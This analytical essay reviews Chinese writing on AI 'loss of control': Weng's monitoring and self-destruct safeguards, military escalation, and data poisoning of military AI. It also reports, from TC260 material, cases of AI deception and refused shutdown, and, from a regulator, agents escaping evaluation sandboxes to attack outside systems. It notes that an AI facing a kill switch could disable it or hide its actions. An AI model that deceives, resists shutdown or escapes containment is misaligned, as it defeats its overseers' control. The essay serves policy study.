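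Yang and Chen come nearest to loss of control with the term 价值取向不可控, "uncontrollable value orientation". Liu Yuqing and colleagues used 价值取向 in 2021 for what a future AGI would want, but Yang and Chen use it for political leanings. They argue that the texts developers use to train a model carry an ideology, so the model may give slanted answers about sensitive events or international relations. As evidence, they cite a study that found OpenAI's GPT-4 the most left-wing of the models it compared and Meta's LLaMA the most right-wing. To address ideological risks, they propose teaching the public to check AI-generated information against several sources, tracing where suspicious content came from, and creating a platform that publishes corrections.

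A shorter passage in the survey deals with 衍生灾变, "derived catastrophe". Yang and Chen fear that connected devices could amplify AI faults into a disaster in the physical world. The risk is one of operational failure, which they attribute to bad design in drones, driverless cars and medical robots. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 because, they write, its software mistook the person for something like a drifting plastic bag. The remedies that would apply are general, such as an expert committee, a dedicated regulator and an early-warning system.

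Zhang Xin's opinion piece in Global Times ends its list of risks with 技术失控, "technology out of control", but readers learn little more about escape from this phrase than from Yang and Chen, who do not mention it.

Backer suggests that this silence arises because Chinese and Western regulators both treat AI as an instrument, like a hammer, that does nothing until a person picks it up. On that view, a state has to watch the people who make and use AI, and does not need to list escape as a risk. Backer himself compares AI to a trained horse or dog, which has a will of its own.

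### Su Ruolin and Jia Kai on the nuclear analogy

Su and Jia, who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, name several eminent supporters of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted to restrict the release of the most advanced AI, and Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison proposed learning from nuclear arms control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in July 2023 for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su and Jia write that Guterres borrowed the idea from Kissinger and Allison, but the pair's article that they cite came out in October, three months after he spoke.

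One of Su and Jia's three main objections to the comparison is that AI spreads much more easily. They borrow a contrast from the environmental campaigner Denis Hayes, who thought that nuclear power needs a central authority while solar power suits loose, self-organised management. They liken AI to solar power because AI developers depend on open-source work and AI only becomes valuable when people apply it in many places.

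AI's risks are harder to specify than nuclear risks. A nuclear inspector knows what a hidden enrichment plant can produce and only has to find it. Su and Jia call this "information asymmetry". With AI, regulators and everyone else are in 共同无知, "common ignorance", because nobody can predict what the harm will be or where it will occur.

Governments can limit nuclear weapons by monitoring scarce uranium and plutonium and large facilities, but rules for AI have to cover algorithms, data and chips. Su and Jia observe that governments and international organisations have already produced a patchwork of very different AI rules.

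They also have political objections. The Soviet Union and the United States barely traded with each other, whereas China and the United States depend on each other's technology and supply chains. Talk of a new Cold War encourages each side to think it must win. Governments that remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted latecomers might also hurry to develop AI before there is a similar treaty.

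Su and Jia never use 失控 ("loss of control") in their 23 pages. They call the danger 扩散 ("spread") and 误用滥用 ("misuse and abuse"), and use the second term to describe Bengio's fear. Yet Bengio also co-wrote the 2024 Science paper on losing control of autonomous AI. Su and Jia therefore answer people who want to keep AI away from terrorists and rivals, but leave out the other reason for strict controls, that the AI itself may be impossible to control.

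Su and Jia's objections are persuasive against copying nuclear treaties but give little reassurance about escape, because an AI that can spread easily is harder to recall once it has escaped. The contrast with uranium is also weaker for the most capable models. Su and Jia themselves write that computing power became a bottleneck once large language models arrived, so a government could track the chips needed to train such a model, although less reliably than it can track plutonium.

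They propose that scholars agree on a more scientific account of AI's risks, explain it to the public and make policy openly, without letting fear drive it. They suggest replacing the nuclear comparison with more apt ones that do not cause panic, such as the internet, biotechnology, electricity, the steam engine and food safety rules. They also propose comparing AI to aspartame and polyethylene because, like them, it is an ingredient in many other products.

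However, an apt comparison may not be reassuring. Their list includes biotechnology because it is decentralised, but a virus that leaks from a laboratory copies itself and cannot be recalled. That is closer to the escape described in TC260's frameworks than any reactor accident would be.

Su and Jia also advise experts to distinguish short-term from long-term risks, and to stop centring every discussion on 超级智能 ("superintelligence") or doomsday while neglecting more realistic present problems. They cite Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 article *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. It is an odd source for setting one kind of concern aside, because Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to see how the two are connected.

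### Qi Haotian's four kinds of relationship

Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same issue of the journal 国际政治研究 as Su and Jia, asks why governments and companies cooperate across borders on some uses of AI and fight over others. He explains this by how much harm a risk could do and by its 可识别度 ("recognisability"), meaning how likely people are to identify it. Engineers can usually find a faulty algorithm or a data leak by testing, but they have more trouble with harm that builds up over years or arises when several systems affect one another. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of relationship.

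| | Easy to recognise | Hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 监管防控, regulation and prevention (AI in nuclear command, flows of personal data) | 竞赛对抗, race and confrontation (autonomous weapons, cyberattacks) |
| Low risk | 协同发展, joint development (smart factories, farming) | 谨慎隔离, cautious separation (AI's electricity use, entertainment) |

Qi argues that rivals can cooperate when they both recognise a serious danger, because the shared threat matters more to them than their distrust. When neither can tell how dangerous a system is or how well the other manages it, each strengthens its own defences and they drift into a race.

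Qi uses 失控 five times in 24 pages. Three of these uses concern weapons, as when he warns that 系统失控 ("a system out of control") in a cyberattack or an autonomous weapon could start or worsen a conflict. Defence scholars have developed this sense much further. In his conclusion, Qi uses the word for risks that spread out of control because of confrontation between states.

Only the remaining use, in Qi's review of earlier research, could mean AI escaping human control. Qi lists studies of 人工智能的失控风险及应对, "AI's risks of loss of control and responses to them", and gives three examples without discussing them. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* are about keeping control of very capable machines, while the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is about people using AI to do harm. Qi also cites TC260's 2024 framework four times, mainly for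 its classification of risks, but never mentions its entry on AI that tries to seize control from humans.

Qi's scheme can still be applied to an AI that escapes human control. An AI able to resist its makers would be very dangerous, and it would be hard to recognise if it behaved well in tests, so the scheme groups it with autonomous weapons, where Qi expects a race. But his reason for expecting one does not fit escape well. He argues that governments compete over autonomous weapons because each fears what the other will gain, and an AI that nobody controls gives neither side an advantage. Fear of such an AI might lead governments to cooperate, as fear of nuclear accidents has, provided that both sides believe in the danger.

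Qi expects hidden risks to become more recognisable as technology improves and data accumulates, and he thinks rivals may then move from confrontation towards regulation. If he is right, better methods for detecting deceptive or uncontrollable AI would help diplomats as well as engineers. His claim is hard to test because he promises measurable variables but gives no way to measure recognisability. Xi and Biden may have reached their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons because the danger was easy to recognise, as Qi believes, or because it was easy to promise something both governments already wanted.

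His remedies are mostly diplomatic: regular talks on technology and policy, common standards, and agreed procedures for emergencies that cross borders.

### Weng Chunlu's four stages

Weng (2025) takes the danger of AI escaping human control much more seriously. *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* begins with the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the idea that modernisation is "reflexive" (自反性), which Weng takes to mean that it produces the forces that obstruct it. Weng's example is nuclear power, a landmark of modern progress that led to Chernobyl. Weng argues that AI is another such landmark, so people should plan against a disaster on the same scale.

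失控 occurs five times in Weng's ten pages. Two of these are in his review of earlier research, where he uses Zhang's phrase, 技术失控, for three very different problems. The first is Bostrom's intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster than people can control. The second is the subject of work by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, cleaning robots that pursue badly specified goals. The third comes from the legal scholar Liu Yanhong, who warns that ChatGPT and other foreign AI could spread ideology and infringe China's digital sovereignty if they operate outside Chinese regulation. Weng's use of the phrase can therefore cover a foreign chatbot that works but that the Chinese government does not supervise.

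He thinks that authorities usually manage risk in two stages, process (过程) and result (结果). When a river rises, for example, officials first decide whether the situation is serious enough to act, then choose measures according to the damage they expect. Weng objects that this neglects who or what causes the risk, and treats the disaster as the end of the matter. He adds a stage at each end, giving 主体—过程—结果—过程: subject, process, result, and a further process in which the harm continues into the future. A principle governs each step from one stage to the next:

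- From subject to process, the principle is transparency. Independent auditors should be able to trace how an algorithm reached a decision, systems should show users what they are about to do and why, and developers should be able to follow data from collection to deletion.
- From process to result, it is prevention, which covers safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy.
- From result to process, it is blocking, which means stopping this generation's AI from harming the next.

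The term 主体 can mean the subject of an action or the party responsible for it, and Weng uses it both ways. When he criticises ordinary risk management for neglecting the 主体, he means companies and researchers who escape responsibility. When he discusses AI, he means the AI itself, whose opaque reasoning makes it hard to find anyone to blame. He notes that AI has no legal personality, so his scheme still needs a human to punish.

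Weng calls AI a subject, but his argument does not require it to be conscious. He could therefore agree with Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (2025), who describe AI in *人工智能与国际关系学* as 类人而非人, "like a human but not human", because it imitates thought and kindness without experiencing either.

His last stage covers the carbon emissions from training models, biometric data that a future superintelligent AI might decrypt and abuse, and the loss of jobs and skills. It does not cover an AI that carries on after it has escaped, although it seems the natural place to do so. His remedies for this stage include energy taxes on wasteful systems and a retraining fund paid for by companies that replace workers.

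### Thresholds, worst cases and redundancy

Weng treats escape as a matter of prevention. He defines an AI system's safety threshold (安全阈值) as the critical point in its development beyond which people can no longer control its risks. He rejects fixed thresholds because they may be so strict that they hold back useful technology, or may stop protecting people when conditions change. He proposes a 呼吸式 ("breathing") boundary, which developers would adjust as they monitor the system's internal state, its surroundings and its past incidents. They would have to explain each change to outside reviewers, show users the current safety level and compensate them if the service got worse.

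This could work for a self-driving car, whose limits should be tighter in fog. It is much less useful for an AI that might escape. Past incidents cannot show where the limit lies for something that has never happened, and a movable limit gives companies room to argue for raising it. Weng places the threshold at the point where people lose control, but gives no number or test for telling when they are close to it.

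In his worst case (最坏情形), AI breaks through human control (突破人类控制), and human values, science and social order then collapse. He applies 底线思维 ("bottom-line thinking") here, a habit of planning for the worst that Chinese officials often recommend. He wants designers to treat such extreme scenarios as threats that are certain to happen, however unlikely they look statistically, and to assume that an AI which has passed its threshold will keep getting worse.

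The technical half of his plan is a "capability seal" (能力封印). Monitors would continuously scan the AI's underlying reasoning as well as its outputs. Developers would build in an ethics check that the AI could not bypass. Important systems would also have a physical cut-off, independent of the software, that trips like a circuit breaker.

The legal half is a "chain of responsibility" (责任锁链):

- Regulators would grade systems by what they can do. Models that can write code on their own would count as high-risk and undergo an audit every month, while the owners of robots would pay a deposit in proportion to the damage the robots could do.
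- If any region detected an extreme risk, it could force a freeze on particular functions of similar systems worldwide until assessors had cleared them.
- Developers would be responsible for their system's extreme behaviour for the rest of their lives.

Grading systems by ability is a good idea, and it corrects a weakness of TC260's 2024 framework, whose emergency controls depended on where a system was used. However, nearly every leading chatbot can now write code, so the high-risk grade would include most of the market and do little to help inspectors decide where to look first. The global freeze would need an international authority or treaty, which Weng does not describe, and Su and Jia consider that kind of centralised control unsuitable for AI. It would also work only on systems whose operators obeyed the order.

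Weng sums up the seal and the chain as 失控即自毁, "lose control and self-destruct". He expects this prospect to make an AI restrain itself before it crosses the line, which assumes the AI can weigh a threat like a state facing nuclear retaliation. Such an AI would also have a reason to disable the mechanism or conceal its actions. Weng does not consider this possibility, although Liu and colleagues had discussed Bostrom's "treacherous turn" four years earlier.

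Redundancy (冗余容错) is the most practical part of the plan. Weng means using different kinds of safeguards rather than duplicates. He compares this to a climber carrying ropes of different materials, so that whatever breaks one may spare another. A city that runs its services with the newest AI would keep a simple offline version to supply water and electricity. A medical chatbot would send some of its answers to a doctor for checking after every set number of questions. For each point of risk, developers would submit at least three technically different safeguards, and independent testers would help select the best combination. These measures suit operational failure very well, and after an AI escape they would at least keep water and electricity running.

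### What Chernobyl can support

Weng does not discuss the limits of his comparison with Chernobyl. By the time of the accident, engineers had used nuclear reactors to generate electricity for three decades, and physicists understood the reaction that destroyed the reactor. The reactor had no aims, could not copy itself and did not resist the people trying to contain it. The accident therefore gives no evidence that an AI could escape human control or would try to.

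The Chernobyl accident is good evidence for Weng's demand for transparency and his warning that a small error can become irreversible before anyone has time to intervene. On the night of 26 April 1986 the staff were running a safety test with several protective systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the design of the control rods made the power rise before it could fall. Soviet specialists had seen the effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators did not know how dangerous it was. The contaminated land also shows why Weng adds a stage after the result. The shutdown button's failure is a problem for his argument, however, because a physical cut-off is one of his main defences and he never considers how it might fail.

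Part of his causal account also fits an accident better than an escape. He writes that worst cases often come from the build-up of everyday risks, so he wants daily checks and backup systems. Neglected faults do accumulate in power stations and hospital software, but an AI that hid its aims might have a better safety record than a clumsy, harmless system.

His bottom-line thinking suggests a reply. He writes that people's ability to predict how AI will develop is fundamentally limited, and concludes that they must plan for catastrophe whether or not they can show that it is likely. If that is right, he does not need Chernobyl as evidence about AI. The comparison only makes the danger vivid, and his argument rests on the rule about planning for the worst case.

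One objection to that rule is that people can imagine many catastrophes and cannot treat all of them as certain. Weng says his limits would not hold back technology, but he does not weigh the expense of monthly audits, lifelong liability and a worldwide freeze. Su and Jia start from almost the same premise, that nobody can foresee AI's risks, but conclude that people should learn to live with uncertainty. Neither conclusion follows from ignorance alone, and choosing between them requires some evidence of what AI systems do when people try to correct them. The cases of deception and refused shutdown reported from TC260's Framework 3.0 are more relevant to that than any comparison with a reactor.

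In his closing pages, Weng describes a machine that people would have to resist, using examples from fiction. He recalls *Summer Wars*, a Japanese animated film in which software with a will of its own brings down social order around the world. He also cites the Wallfacers from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* and its sequels, who keep their plans in their heads because the enemy can observe everything else. He suggests that societies might need a similar profession in critical fields, whose members would live entirely apart from AI so that it could never learn how they think. He admits that this may sound like science fiction.

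## Military writing on losing control of weapons and wars

Weng Chunlu imagined people resisting a machine with a will of its own, but Chinese defence writers usually worry about a war that nobody can stop, even though officers on both sides are still giving the orders. They often describe this danger without using 失控 ("loss of control"). *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) reproduces seven Chinese passages on the risks of AI in military command, none of which contains 失控. The passages instead use 误判 ("misjudgement"), 虚警 ("false alarms") and 冲突意外升级 ("unintended escalation of conflict").

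### What commanders fear losing

Chinese military theory assumes that commanders can control the course of a crisis. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, Bresnick (2024) notes that official PLA guidance from 2013 treats measured escalation as a possible means to political goals. Chinese strategists seemed optimistic that planning and technology would let Beijing direct a limited conventional war, though they were less confident about a nuclear one. For them, losing control of a war would therefore be a disaster in itself and would also take away an instrument of policy.

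One fear is that AI will speed up a crisis so much that an admiral who phones the capital for instructions may get them after the software on both sides has reacted. *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a review of the academic debate, mentions war-game research which concluded that AI makes crises escalate faster than people can manage.

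Another risk is bad information. Zhu and colleagues describe how an enemy could contaminate the data an army uses to train its AI, so that the system reports false reconnaissance and leads the army into a trap. Even a system that works perfectly may recommend a move so unexpected that the other side cannot work out the intention behind it and assumes the worst. Leaders who believe their machines never fail may also show off their forces more recklessly.

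The last is that political leaders may be left with only bad choices. Huang Zhong (2020), a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, argues in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力*, on AI weapons and the struggle for power, that a state losing a war of intelligent weapons would be tempted to use tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative in one area. Huang adds that the winning side would be more willing to threaten strategic nuclear strikes. In this account, both governments act deliberately and nothing malfunctions.

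### From a cyberattack to a nuclear launch

Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology set out a more detailed chain in 2021, according to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. With some steps filled in from other Chinese writing in the same article, it goes roughly like this:

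1. During a crisis, a cyberattack that uses AI paralyses (瘫痪) part of a country's nuclear weapons system. The malware can change its own code to avoid detection.
2. The defenders cannot tell who did it. It may be their main adversary, or terrorists who want to set two nuclear powers against each other.
3. They have very little time to find out. If the country follows a policy of launch-on-warning, it fires as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles, before any of them explode, so its leaders cannot wait for proof.
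4. The leaders fear that the attack is the prelude to a strike that will destroy their weapons, and the pressure to use them first increases.

A person gives the order at the end of this chain, so requiring a human decision would not prevent it. AI matters mainly at the start, where it makes the attack faster and harder to trace. Ordinary malware could produce the same panic, which suggests that much of the danger comes from launch-on-warning.

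It is uncertain whether China has a launch-on-warning policy. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the US Defense Department believes that it is building sensors on the ground and in space that would give it the option of launching on warning. Chinese experts expect AI to screen warning data quickly and separate real alarms from false ones, which would give leaders more time. But AI could also weaken the chain. Other analysts, writing in the Journal of Intelligence, recommended extra backup networks and a layout that attackers would find harder to map. These precautions are useful whether or not the attacker uses AI.

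### What Chinese defence journals said in 2020–2022

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the largest sample. Bresnick read 130 articles published in Chinese journals between January 2020 and December 2022, and looked most closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Of those 59, 20 were by authors from the PLA and its academies, 16 by people in the defence industry, and 12 by academics at civilian universities. The other 11 had no stated affiliation or came from companies and a ministry. His Lawfare article, published three months later, draws on more than 50 articles and focuses on escalation.

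These writers did not trust the AI of the time. They thought it was suited to narrow tasks with clear limits, but could not distinguish soldiers from civilians or explain its advice. Some feared that an enemy could fool a neural network with specially altered inputs, or break into a system and take control of it.

Chinese military writers also worried about training data. China had not fought a war for more than four decades, and its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of real combat, so a weapon trained on exercise data might behave differently in battle. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper.

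Testing could not fully make up for this. The paper argued that an autonomous weapon could not be tried in every situation it might meet, and that tests were expensive, could themselves be dangerous and lacked common standards. It called for manufacturers to test each component and then the combined system, since a drone that flies safely alone may behave badly in a swarm.

Almost every article Bresnick reviewed on escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology expected large-scale military use of AI to increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises. Others warned that governments racing each other might deploy systems before testing them properly, and that autonomous weapons could push opposing sides towards "infinite escalation".

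This near-unanimity is better evidence of what these specialists fear than of how many Chinese officers share the fear. To build the CSET sample, Bresnick searched for titles and abstracts that combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon", and people who choose to write about strategic stability tend to think that something threatens it.

The articles also mostly concern earlier technology, such as image recognition, drones and missile guidance, since the last of them appeared a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bresnick adds that censorship and self-censorship may have shaped what was published. He does not treat the articles as PLA guidance, and in September 2024 he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises. Still, the articles' complaints about China's own testing and data are fairly credible, because they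 were written in Chinese for other Chinese specialists and open criticism of the PLA can damage a career.

### AI in nuclear command

Su and Yuan, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compiled their bibliography for the European Leadership Network and published it in November 2023. The Chinese authors they quote see several uses for AI in nuclear forces, including analysing intelligence, protecting communications and aiming missiles. According to one article, launchers with more autonomy are technically achievable, and the obstacles are reliability, law and moral opinion, and the military's own trust.

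Most of the worries concern warning systems. According to one passage, people find it hard to intervene and stop a false alarm when early warning becomes "intelligent". According to another, nobody is likely to believe an AI that issues an instruction without explaining it. Officers who trust the machine may therefore act on a false alarm, while officers who distrust it may ignore a real one. Su and Yuan found general agreement among the policy experts, academics and some PLA officers they read that AI should only assist strategic command and that humans should make the final decision, even if the technology advances rapidly.

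By 2025, the debate had changed less than the technology had. In an April 2025 article cited by China Brief, Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies described several ways AI in nuclear command could raise the risk of escalation. Other experts China Brief cites, some writing as early as 2021, feared that a rival's intelligence service might mistake faked videos of leaders for real ones, and that AI would judge badly in a field with so few real events to learn from.

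Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* that the United States is letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons, and that this could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes and make a crisis more likely to escalate. Both work at civilian universities in Shanghai.

Some Chinese experts think the danger is exaggerated. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong's *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020) describes AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. It concludes that AI would strengthen the conventional deterrence of major powers without disturbing the stability that rests on nuclear weapons. China Brief reports similar objections from the same journal and year, probably from this article. The objections are that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy reinforced missile silos, and that no navy can deploy enough underwater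 drones to search whole oceans for submarines.

These physical arguments strongly counter the fear that AI will let one side destroy the other's missiles. But they do little about the risk of a false alarm, because a warning system can mislead a government even when its missiles are safe from attack.

### The Biden–Xi agreement of November 2024

Xi and Biden agreed on human control of nuclear decisions when they met in Lima. It was the first common position the two countries' leaders had taken on AI and nuclear weapons, but they did not turn it into a treaty or agree on any way to verify it.

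The agreement is also narrower than what some Chinese scholars had wanted. Twenty months earlier, Zhu and colleagues suggested that the two governments might both agree not to hand nuclear command and control systems over to AI. The presidents' agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Brief points out that a military can use AI for early warning, data processing and targeting while people remain involved in the decision. A president who had ten minutes to respond to a warning that AI had filtered, with options that AI had drafted, would still comply with the agreement.

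The omission matters because the Chinese authors think most of the risk arises before the final decision, from tampered data, false alarms and lack of time. The agreement guards against a machine that launches on its own. In June 2024 Bresnick had suggested talks on limiting AI's role in nuclear command and on standards for testing military AI. Such measures would address more of the chain that the defence university's analysts described, but they are harder to agree on because each side would have to reveal something about its systems.

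### The Defence Ministry's statement of March 2026

The Defence Ministry's best-known use of 失控 about AI came on 11 March 2026. A journalist asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang listed things that could lead to 技术失控, "technology out of control", starting with the unrestricted militarisation of AI and the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty.

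Tencent News carried the Chinese and English from the ministry's WeChat account, and the two differ in several places.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 推进人工智能军事化 | pushing ahead with the militarisation of AI | "application of AI by the military" |
| 防止失控 (headline) | preventing loss of control | "to Avoid Technological Runaway" |
| 甚至使……灾难场景成为现实 | even make the disaster scenes in *The Terminator* a reality | "A dystopia … could one day come true" |
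| 绝对军事霸权 | absolute military hegemony | "absolute military dominance" |
| No equivalent | | "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control" |

"Runaway" suggests a machine moving by itself, like a runaway train. 失控 suggests this less strongly, and in the Chinese headline it could refer to a weapon, a battle or a whole war. The English headline limits the loss of control to technology. It also adds "one day," which makes the disaster seem more distant, and describes the American conduct a little more mildly.

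The additional sentence about weapons is the largest difference. etnet's *劍指美國AI軍事化，中國國防部：反對利用AI損害他國主權和領土安全* (2026), a Hong Kong agency report based on the ministry's website, has the same Chinese wording as Tencent News, so the Tencent repost did not simply drop the sentence. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) quoted the added demand for human control of weapons as Beijing's position, although Jiang's published Chinese answer asked only that humans lead (由人主导) the military use of AI.

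The translators probably did not invent the demand. In December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference (Zhu Rongsheng 2021, *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, on Chinese-American responses to military AI). According to Su and Yuan, the position paper already required human control of "relevant weapon systems" and said that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The suspension requirement is more useful because an engineer can test it, but neither version of the March statement includes it.

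On 24 September 2026 Jiang answered another question about American military AI, and this time the demand appeared in Chinese. Sina Finance's short news item *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026) quotes him as saying that weapon systems must always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制下) and within international rules. The item does not contain 失控, though it may have left out part of his answer.

Both answers concerned the United States. Jiang did not name any Chinese system that might get out of control or describe any Chinese safeguard. In the March answer, Jiang treated loss of control as a consequence of how a particular government behaves, and implied that countries that follow the principle of "AI for good" avoid it. The journal articles, by contrast, describe the same faults in China's AI as in America's.

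### Does any military text describe an escape?

Ministry spokesman Jiang's reference to *The Terminator* comes closest to describing an AI escape, and it is the most official mention of anything like one in Chinese military statements on AI. In the films, a military AI becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when people try to switch it off, which combines escape with escalation. But Jiang was using a famous American film to embarrass Americans. He did not explain how such an AI could arise, and the remedies he proposed were human leadership, UN governance and an end to the pursuit of hegemony.

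Defence journals contain only hints of concern about losing control. Bresnick's CSET report lists concerns about trustworthy AI in a table, with eight examples about explaining what a system does and two about controlling it. One of the two is that humans may be unable to control AI completely, which could endanger society. It comes from articles on legal subjects by Du Jin and Zhang Guyue in general academic journals, so it is weak evidence of what soldiers think. Bresnick's Lawfare article mentions fears of losing control of autonomous systems whose actions then contribute to a conflict. A drone that kept firing after a ceasefire would fit that description even if it had no aims of its own.

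Su and Yuan quote a more suggestively worded passage on intelligence systems, which warns that increasingly autonomous decision-making could bring 反噬 to nuclear early warning. The official-sounding translation is "backlash", but the word literally describes an animal that turns and bites its master. However, the passage is about intelligence methods that undermine stability between great powers, and it does not describe a system that resists its operators.

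The clearest sentence about losing control of weapons comes from civilians. Zhu and colleagues, discussing which weapons governments could most easily agree to ban, write that autonomous weapons which evolve and copy themselves have broken away from human control (脱离了人类掌控), and that armies above all must not use such an unpredictable superintelligence. They cite a 2009 English-language article by Armin Krishnan for the idea. They then return immediately to arms control without discussing how a weapon could acquire these abilities.

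Neither Bresnick nor China Brief describes an article in which a PLA author imagines a weapon that pursues its own goals and prevents people from stopping it. Both focused on technical obstacles, escalation and nuclear risks, and Bresnick read journals rather than military newspapers, so such an article could easily exist. If it does, it was not prominent enough to affect their account of Chinese defence writers' fears.

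### Human control and rapid adoption

While Chinese officials call for human control, the PLA is adopting AI as quickly as it can. Xi told the army in 2017 to speed up 智能化 ("intelligentisation"), the use of AI and related technology throughout the military, and the 2021 five-year plan repeated the goal. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general who then headed the army's science and technology commission, called intelligentisation a chance for 弯道超车, overtaking a competitor on a bend. In October 2026 PLA Daily published *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, on seizing the moment for intelligentisation. It opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology changes how armies fight almost by force, often against the commander's will. Under that headline, the remark is a reason to keep up, though it could also have been used as a warning about losing control.

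The Chinese military writers in these journals want reliable, controllable AI because they want to win with it, and soldiers will not use a weapon they distrust. Their articles do not support the view that the talk of control is only propaganda against Washington. Bresnick found that they called AI a "double-edged sword" and still favoured developing it. For them, better control and faster adoption go together, unless a race leads someone to skip the tests.

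Their view of the danger also gives China little reason to hold back on its own. If the problem is two militaries reacting to each other at machine speed, and only one army stops, the other's machines keep running. Ding and Jiang therefore advise China to vigorously build up its capacity for intelligent warfare while promoting global rules. If the danger were instead an AI escaping its own makers, a country could reduce it by not building that AI, whatever its rivals did.

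Official statements are poor evidence of restraint. Su and Yuan found no detailed measures in the 2021 position paper, and thought it unlikely that China would propose rules limiting the development of military AI. A Chinese working paper of July 2022 accepted weapons with "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they are always under human control. It did not specify how much a person must do to be in control, so an officer who launches a swarm and watches it choose its targets might meet the requirement.

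Zhu and colleagues do not find American promises about nuclear command very credible, because the Pentagon avoids discussing the AI it is adding to aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, such as the B-2. The same objection applies equally to China. China Brief describes Beijing as opaque about its nuclear build-up and any specific plans for AI in nuclear weapons, so outsiders cannot compare its promises with what its forces are installing.

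## Two security officials on AI risk in September 2026

In the first half of September 2026, two Chinese security officials each listed AI's dangers. On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of a bureau at the CAC, the internet regulator, warned of "extreme" loss of control and pointed to recent incidents at technology companies. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, set out six risks, none of which was an AI that people could not control. Xi Jinping, who outranks both, had spoken of loss of control in July, so Chen's seniority over Wang is not enough to make his list the better guide to official priorities.

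### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July with four proposals on governing AI worldwide. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, takes its title from one of them, "strengthen awareness of risk and ensure safety and controllability". In that proposal, Xi repeated the demand in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that AI always remain under human control. He also called for timely improvements to 防范失控的措施, "measures to prevent loss of control".

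Xi did not specify who might lose control of what. He wanted AI to be a 可信工具, a "trusted tool", and a tool has no will of its own. He also compared it to a 千里马, a horse that can cover a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. A horse can escape its rider's control, but 千里马 is a common Chinese figure for great talent, so the comparison is weak evidence that he was thinking of AI escaping human control. One of his questions to the conference is better evidence. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) quotes him asking how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think.

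His remedies mostly concern people's use of AI. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for safeguards against 滥用恶用, "abuse and malicious use". Of these measures, emergency response would matter most if an AI escaped human control, but a government needs it just as much after an ordinary cyberattack. The Xinhua reporters also explained the danger mainly through familiar problems, such as biased algorithms, information cocoons and the abuse of personal data, though they added that China was working to prevent AI 失控 from turning on human welfare (反噬).

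Xi's phrase "intrinsic and derivative risks" doesn't settle the matter either. If he meant TC260's categories, the derivative risks include unemployment as well as an AI that competes with people for control. The Xinhua reporters gave technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems as examples of the two kinds of risk, without saying which was which, and did not mention escape.

### Wang Lihong's five challenges

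Wang, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, spoke to state television at a press conference for the 2026 Cybersecurity Week. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) gives the five challenges in this order:

1. AI has inherent weaknesses that engineers cannot easily remove. Its reasoning is opaque, a tiny change to an input can produce a wrong answer, and training data can introduce bias. This severely limits its use where safety matters and there is little room for error.
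2. Models have made a leap in capability that overturns traditional security, and the risk of extreme loss of control is becoming apparent (极端失控风险显现).
3. AI agents are spreading quickly, so that the danger is moving from harmful content to harmful actions. OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in early 2026, can run commands on a user's computer and open files across networks.
4. People misuse AI to spread false information and to enter ethically risky fields such as genetics, and AI is reducing demand for traditional labour.
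5. "Certain countries" practise technological hegemony through export controls, false test reports about other countries' models, and training data that spreads their own values.

The second challenge covers two developments. First, some of the most advanced models have become much better at finding software flaws, which makes attacks easier and weakens defences that rely on patches and fixed rules. A criminal can use a model for this while it remains under human control. Second, Wang said several technology giants had recently reported 大模型失控事件, "incidents of large models out of control". During safety evaluations, agents had got round their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and had accessed and attacked real systems outside. The July attack by OpenAI agents on the platform Hugging Face fits this description.

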